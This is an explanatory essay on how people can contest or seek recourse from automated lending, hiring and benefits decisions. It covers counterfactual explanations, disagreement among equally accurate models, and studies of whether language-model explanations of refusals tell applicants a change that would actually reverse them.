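Contesting a refusal and seeking recourse require different information. Applicants contest a refusal when they suspect the lender made a mistake, and seek recourse when they accept that the refusal was sound. If the model misread a payslip, the applicant needs to know what income it used, and advice to earn more is useless. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that lender and applicant can cooperate over recourse but are adversaries when the applicant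 contests a decision, because a lender that reveals its own mistakes may lose trust or face legal claims.

### Two ways for a decision to be wrong

Suppose a lender wants to lend only to people who will repay, and approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above 80 per cent. A hundred applicants have identical files, and 70 of them would repay. The lender's policy is to refuse all 100, because based on their files each has a 70 per cent chance, but it will be wrong about the 70 who would have repaid. If instead 85 of the 100 would repay, and the model underestimates their chance at 75 per cent, the lender will refuse all 100 when its own policy is to approve them.

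Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, separate these errors by defining three decisions:

- The normatively correct decision is to approve if the person would in fact repay.
- The epistemically correct decision is to approve if P(Y = 1 | x) > τ, where P is the true probability that someone with the facts x will repay and τ is the lender's threshold.
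- The actual decision is to approve if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the recorded facts, which may contain mistakes.

A decision that differs from the normatively correct one is wrong about the person. A decision that differs from the epistemically correct one is wrong given the facts, because the estimate or the record is inaccurate.

Both definitions hold the lender to its own aims. This is practical because most disputes never reach a court, and an applicant is more likely to persuade a lender that it has failed by its own standard than that the standard is wrong. But the definitions leave out objections to the standard itself, for example that an 80 per cent threshold is too strict or that the training data reflect past discrimination.

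### Why a strange explanation proves little

People often hope that an absurd explanation will give them grounds to contest a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example of such an explanation from German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loans. Their model refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344, but would have approved them for 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight, meaning a larger request improved the applicant's chances.

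Both results conflict with the sensible intuitions that nearly identical applicants should get the same decision and that asking for more money should not help. If the first intuition is right, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but it could be the approval of the larger loan. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, in general, even when an intuition is correct, a counterfactual that conflicts with it shows only that the model makes a wrong decision somewhere near the applicant.

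They construct a simple model to show how this can happen. Each person's true chance of repaying is x, and the lender should approve anyone above 0.5. The faulty model estimates the chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x when it is above, so it approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. These three applicants, based on their examples, all receive the right decision, although the explanations look wrong:

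| Applicant's x | Decision | Explanation | Why it looks wrong | Where the error is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Refused | Counterfactual: approved at 0.26 | Almost identical people get different decisions | The approval at 0.26 |
| 0.60 | Approved | LIME: the estimate falls as x rises | Someone more likely to repay should score higher | The estimates nearby, though the decisions between 0.5 and 0.7 are all right |
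| 0.55 | Approved | Anchor: approved anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75 | Nobody below 0.5 should qualify | The approvals below 0.5 |

LIME provides the weakest evidence of the three, because the clash shows only that an estimate is wrong, and a wrong estimate can still lead to the right decision. Even this holds only if LIME's linear formula fits the model closely enough near the applicant.

The result for anchors has an important exception. In the table, the sound rule would not exclude the applicant at 0.55, though it would exclude some of their neighbours. An applicant who does meet the conditions of a sound rule has a much stronger case. If anyone with a credit score of at least 560 and an income of at least $30,000 qualifies for the loan, and the applicant has both, the refusal is wrong. The applicant can prove this from the rule and the file, without an anchor.

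Intuitions can also be wrong. A lender may properly approve an 18-year-old and refuse an otherwise identical 17-year-old. A very high income may come with irregular cash flow that makes repayment less likely.

A strange explanation can still be a sign of a bad model. The model that favoured the larger loan was a decision tree that Freiesleben and colleagues had allowed to overfit. It was right in 68 per cent of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in about 70 per cent. A developer who saw the explanation should fix the model. For the applicant, Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that should overturn the decision. A clash with a sound intuition might reasonably justify a review, but a lender could not reverse every decision with an odd explanation, because most models make errors on cases similar to some applicant's.

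### When equally good models disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that bear more directly on the applicant's own case. One is that models the lender had no reason to choose between give different decisions for the applicant. Training a model involves many arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets its starting point, and different choices can produce equally accurate models that give different decisions for the same person. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) points out that an applicant may have grounds to question a refusal if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

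Suppose a lender trains 20 such models, and 13 refuse the applicant while 7 approve. Only one answer is right given the applicant's file and the lender's threshold, so at least 7 of the models are wrong. A model drawn at random from the same process therefore has at least about a 35 per cent chance of being wrong about this applicant. In general, the chance of error is at least the smaller of the two shares, min{P(approve), P(refuse)}. This bound assumes that the file is accurate.

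The figure is approximate because 20 models are a small sample. If the lender trained thousands of models, the share that would approve could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 59 per cent, so the true bound could be as low as 15 per cent.

The 35 per cent is also easy to misread as the probability that this particular refusal is wrong. If the right answer is to refuse, all 13 refusals are right. The split shows that the lender's process is unreliable for this applicant, which is a good reason for a person to decide the case, but it does not show that the applicant should get the loan. If all 20 models refuse, the bound is zero, but they could still all make the same mistake because they were trained on the same data.

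Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to tell applicants how much such models disagree about them. The lender would have to draw the models at random, without looking at the applicant's file, so that it couldn't choose ones that agree.

How often this evidence would help depends on the task. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether people will reoffend. They built simple scoring models from records of about 17,500 releases and found that similarly accurate models agreed about individuals much more often than in the theoretical worst case. Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk score when the models disagree. A lender could similarly approve anyone whom at least one of its equally good models would approve,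 though it would also make some extra bad loans.

In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that, among 1,500 trained models, equally valid ones could make conflicting predictions for the same patient. Larger models conflicted less often when their size made them more accurate. Combining several models and letting them abstain when they disagreed also reduced conflicts and improved accuracy. A hospital could send the cases where the models abstained to a doctor.

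### What carries over to language models

The theorems concern conventional predictive models, which a lender can train repeatedly, unlike a language model it rents. The lender could compare language models from several vendors, but these don't come from one selection process, so it would first have to show that they are equally accurate on its own files.

A lender can more easily check whether one language model gives the same person different answers. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had language models rewrite consumers' complaints about US financial companies, each in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social classes. The models were told to keep every fact. GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and Jev then decided whether each complaint deserved no action, a non-monetary remedy or money. Jev is a model that gives a probability for each option.

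Two versions of the same complaint, written in different styles, led to different decisions about money between 2.6 and 6.3 per cent of the time. Most of this variation was not visible in group averages. Complaints in styles associated with older, better-educated and richer people received monetary remedies slightly more often, but every gap was within half a percentage point. Some rewrites changed the facts. Of two other language models, one flagged 3.3 per cent of the rewrites as materially different from the original and the other flagged 11.7 per cent, but decisions still differed among the rewrites that neither model flagged.

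Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in one standard style before the decision. For GPT-4o mini, this removed most of the gaps by education and class but did not make individual decisions more stable. Someone auditing only the differences between groups would have concluded that the change worked.

The arithmetic for the 20 models also applies to 20 versions of one complaint, as long as the facts are the same in each. Agreement across versions is even weaker evidence than agreement across models, because the same model processes every version and can repeat the same mistake.

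### Wrong data and overlooked facts

Incorrect data is the simplest ground for contesting a decision and the one that transfers most easily to language models. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to show applicants the data used and let them run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs. If the applicant proves that their income is $38,000, the model approves the corrected file, and the model is sound, then the refusal was wrong. The lender can hardly deny that the model is sound while using it to decide everyone else's applications.

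Applicants need to see all the data used in the decision, because many errors are in records they did not supply. A credit history may list the same debt twice, or a search of public records may return a court judgment against someone with the same name. If the lender uses a language model, it should run both the original and corrected files several times, because a single changed answer could be due to chance.

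People affected by a decision can also point to relevant facts it left out. A student accused of cheating might produce early drafts and a version history, and a loan applicant might produce a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should consider such facts because people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. They also offer a proof that, on average, an optimal model with more information makes no more wrong decisions than one with less.

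As stated, that proof works only if the lender's threshold is 50 per cent. Suppose a lender with an 80 per cent threshold has 200 applicants with identical files, of whom 170 would repay. Each has an 85 per cent chance of repaying, so the lender approves them all and makes 30 wrong decisions. It then learns a new fact that divides them into two groups of 100. In the first group 95 would repay, and in the second 75 would. The lender refuses everyone in the second group because 75 per cent is below its threshold. It makes 5 bad loans but wrongly refuses 75 people, so its wrong decisions rise from 30 to 80.

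The new fact still helps the lender, because an 80 per cent threshold counts one bad loan as heavily as four wrongful refusals, and the weighted total of errors falls from 120 to 95. More information therefore helps the lender by its own weighting, but it may not reduce the number of people with good reason to complain. An applicant with favourable evidence should still be able to submit it.

A conventional model has a fixed list of inputs, so a loan applicant with a new fact outside that list has to persuade a person that it matters. A language model can read new evidence, such as an employment contract, along with the rest of the file. But a changed answer does not show that the contract deserved so much weight, because models also change their answers in response to irrelevant hints. A loan officer still has to judge whether the new fact should count.

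Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that European data-protection law arguably already entitles people to much of this evidence. They acknowledge that providing it could be costly and could expose trade secrets. They leave open who should produce the evidence or mediate when the lender does not want to find its own mistakes.

### Which counterfactuals the applicant gets to see

Huang and Grote are more optimistic about counterfactuals, if people receive the right ones. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" could be enough to demand a review. In Kyle Behm's case, the important counterfactual is that he would have got an interview if he had scored better on the personality test. He would also have had to show that his bipolar disorder caused the low score and did not affect his ability to do the job. Behm had reports from previous jobs to support this. Someone with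 the same counterfactual but no such reports might have no case.

Many counterfactuals are true of the same decision. A rejected candidate might have got an interview with one more year of experience, with a PhD or as a member of another race. The employer could disclose the counterfactual about experience and withhold the one about race. Huang and Grote argue that the candidate should be able to use any of these counterfactuals, even if another involves a smaller change, because there is often no objective way to say which change is smallest.

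A single counterfactual will also rarely help someone both contest a decision and seek recourse. Someone who wants to contest a decision usually needs to know whether it depended on things they can't easily change, such as race or age, while someone who wants recourse needs to know what they can change. Huang and Grote add that an employer could not rule out discrimination by changing one attribute at a time. A model might reject a woman from an ethnic minority and still reject her if only her sex or only her race were different, but accept her if both were. For ten attributes, there are 1,023 combinations to check.

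Some errors are visible only to people with expert knowledge. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a model puts at high risk of chronic fatigue. According to the counterfactual explanation, his risk would be low if he ate meat, which seems reasonable because vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The counterfactual identifies the pattern that doesn't fit him, but he has to know about iron and thalassaemia to notice the mismatch.

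A counterfactual helps someone find a clerical error only if it happens to involve the information that was recorded wrongly. In another of their examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has wrongly recorded her debts as too high for her income. She may notice the mistake if the bank tells her what debt-to-income ratio would have been low enough, since hers is already below that, but not if it tells her only that a larger deposit would have been enough.

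Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the model several questions of their own, with help from a caseworker like the free experts Vredenburgh proposed. Behm could ask about the personality test, and a medically trained caseworker could suggest questions to Yaojun. The number of questions would have to be limited, because someone with unlimited access could copy the model or extract private information from it.

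That limit would be especially tight for a language model, because its answers vary and each version of the file would need several runs. An applicant who had 20 runs and used five for each version could compare the original with only three alternatives. Huang and Grote have not tested their proposal, and they leave open how much cost is reasonable. They also assume that the model makes the decision alone. If an employee makes the final decision, the applicant would also need to know how that person used the model's recommendation.

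### A true reason that leads to another refusal

Recourse should improve the person's situation as well as change the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues describe an applicant who improves their situation, receives the loan and repays it. The applicant whom the German Credit model refused could get a loan by asking to borrow 38 more, but this would not make them more likely to repay.

An explanation can give a correct reason for a decision and still be bad advice. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* gives an example from US public housing, in which a family has more than $100,000 in net assets and also owns a suitable home. Under federal rules, either fact is enough to bar the family. Gemma-4-12B, an open model from Google, received the rules and the application. Its explanation correctly stated that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the right regulation. But if the family reduces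 its assets and applies again, the housing agency will refuse it for owning a home.

In this study, ordinary code applies the rules and makes the decision, and the language model only writes the explanation. Arunkumar V could therefore compute exactly whether an explanation had recourse validity, which means that some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision without changing what the person is asking for. Telling a student to apply for a different kind of grant, for example, would not count.

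A refusal may have several independent reasons, each a minimal set of facts that is enough for refusal whatever else the file contains. An explanation has recourse validity only if it cites at least one changeable fact from every independent reason. Otherwise, the person can change everything it mentions and still be refused for a reason it didn't address.

The family's assets and its home are separate reasons with no fact in common, so the explanation has to mention both. If a lender refuses someone because their rent and their debts are each too high for their income, an explanation that cites only income is enough, because income is part of both reasons.

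Arunkumar V adapted seven rule systems. Four control access to software or documents, and three decide eligibility for food assistance, public housing and student aid in the United States. For six of the systems, in 95 to 100 per cent of refusals where several reasons applied, no single correct reason gave the person a way to change the decision. In the seventh, the reasons shared a fact, so any one of them was enough.

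### How often explanations offered a way out

Twenty language models wrote 141,750 explanations of these refusals. For refusals with one reason, whether the explanation cited a correct reason predicted recourse validity well, with an AUC of 0.93 for the smaller open models. For refusals with several reasons, the AUC across all 20 models was 0.49, no better than guessing. For 37 per cent of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason, no change to the cited facts would have reversed the refusal.

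LLM judges also had trouble telling whether the stated reasons were correct. They rated 84 to 89 per cent of explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, and their AUCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.62. They did better when asked whether changing exactly the facts named would reverse the decision. GPT-6 Luna reached 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67. A developer would therefore need some cases with known answers to find out which judges to trust.

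More capable models did better. On refusals with several reasons, five commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI offered recourse 92 to 99 per cent of the time. The 11 smallest open models ranged from 23 to 70 per cent. All groups did worse as the number of reasons increased, as this table of average recourse validity shows, in per cent:

| Independent reasons | Small open models | Small open models, asked for every rule | Four open models with reasoning switched on | Commercial models | Fewest facts the person must change |
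|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 59 | 90 | 97 | 99 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 33 | 71 | 92 | 98 | 2.9 |
| 4 or more | 12 | 43 | 76 | 84 | 4.5 |

The last row is based on only 34 refusals. The commercial models mostly ran with little reasoning effort, and more effort helped some of them. On these refusals, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 76 to 93 per cent, but Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only from 76 to 78.

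Applicants could not have reversed many of the refusals. In the three benefit programmes, facts that a person can't change, such as citizenship or a conviction that permanently bars them, were enough to decide between 45 and 86 per cent of the refusals with several reasons. These figures count every possible combination of facts equally, so they do not show how common such cases are among real applicants. Someone in this position needs to know that no change will help, but the study did not measure whether the models' explanations would include this.

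### What improved the explanations

A one-sentence request to name every rule behind the refusal raised recourse validity by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that had scored below 90 per cent. The commercial models had less room to improve and gained at most five points. Asking a model to tell the person exactly what to change made almost no difference.

The drawback is a longer explanation that may include irrelevant facts. An explanation that cited every changeable fact in the file would always pass the test but be of little use. A longer explanation can also conflict with the official commentary on Regulation B, which states that more than four reasons are unlikely to help a refused borrower. A lender that followed the commentary could therefore leave out a fifth reason that was enough for refusal.

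When a decision follows rules, the code that applies them can also compute the full list of reasons, so the language model only has to put that list into clear prose. Three open models that received the full list offered recourse 95 per cent of the time on average, compared with 23 to 40 per cent with the original instructions.

Recourse validity is still a generous measure, because it counts an explanation as a success if any change to the cited facts would work, even one the explanation never suggests. Arunkumar V therefore reran the rules with the specific changes that the explanations proposed. When the same three models had to state exactly what should change, their advice worked only 17 to 21 per cent of the time, although 25 to 34 per cent of their explanations had recourse validity. In a wider test of 13 models writing directly to the person, the advice worked 8 to 56 per cent of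 the time, while recourse validity ranged from 37 to 95 per cent.

The calculation treats each fact as something the person can change separately, but the family that sells its home may receive enough money to exceed the asset limit again. Huang and Grote make the same point about counterfactuals in general, which usually ignore how changing one fact, such as income, affects another, such as savings.

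The study is a single-author preprint, and its rules are simplified. Its food-assistance rules, for example, cover only one-person households. A language model identified the facts that each explanation cited. Its results led to the same verdict as the author's labels for 95 per cent of 200 sampled explanations. Nobody else labelled the sample, and nobody manually checked the step that extracted the proposed changes. No applicants took part. The main argument depends little on these details because it follows from the rules alone, but the percentages for particular models are much less certain.

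### When the language model makes the decision

If a language model makes the decision, nobody can compute the independent reasons from a set of rules. The lender could ask the model what would have changed its decision, but *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found problems with the answers. The strongest models nearly always named a change that would reverse the decision, but it was usually far larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest such change, most of the answers failed to reverse the decision.

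Suppose the model's explanation gives the refused applicant, whose income is $28,000, an income that would have been enough for approval. If it gives $90,000 when $31,000 would do, the applicant might give up. If it gives $29,000 and that would not have been enough, the applicant might reapply too soon.

The lender can find a better target by running the model on altered files. If the model refuses the applicant at $28,000 and approves them at $60,000, the lender can try the midpoint and keep halving the range. Five steps would narrow it to $1,000. Each step needs several runs, and the method assumes that a higher income never counts against the applicant. If no income is high enough for approval, the lender would have to vary other facts as well to find the second ground for refusal. The target holds only while the lender keeps the same model and instructions. A newer model could refuse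 an applicant who has spent a year raising their income to the target, unless the lender agrees to honour it.
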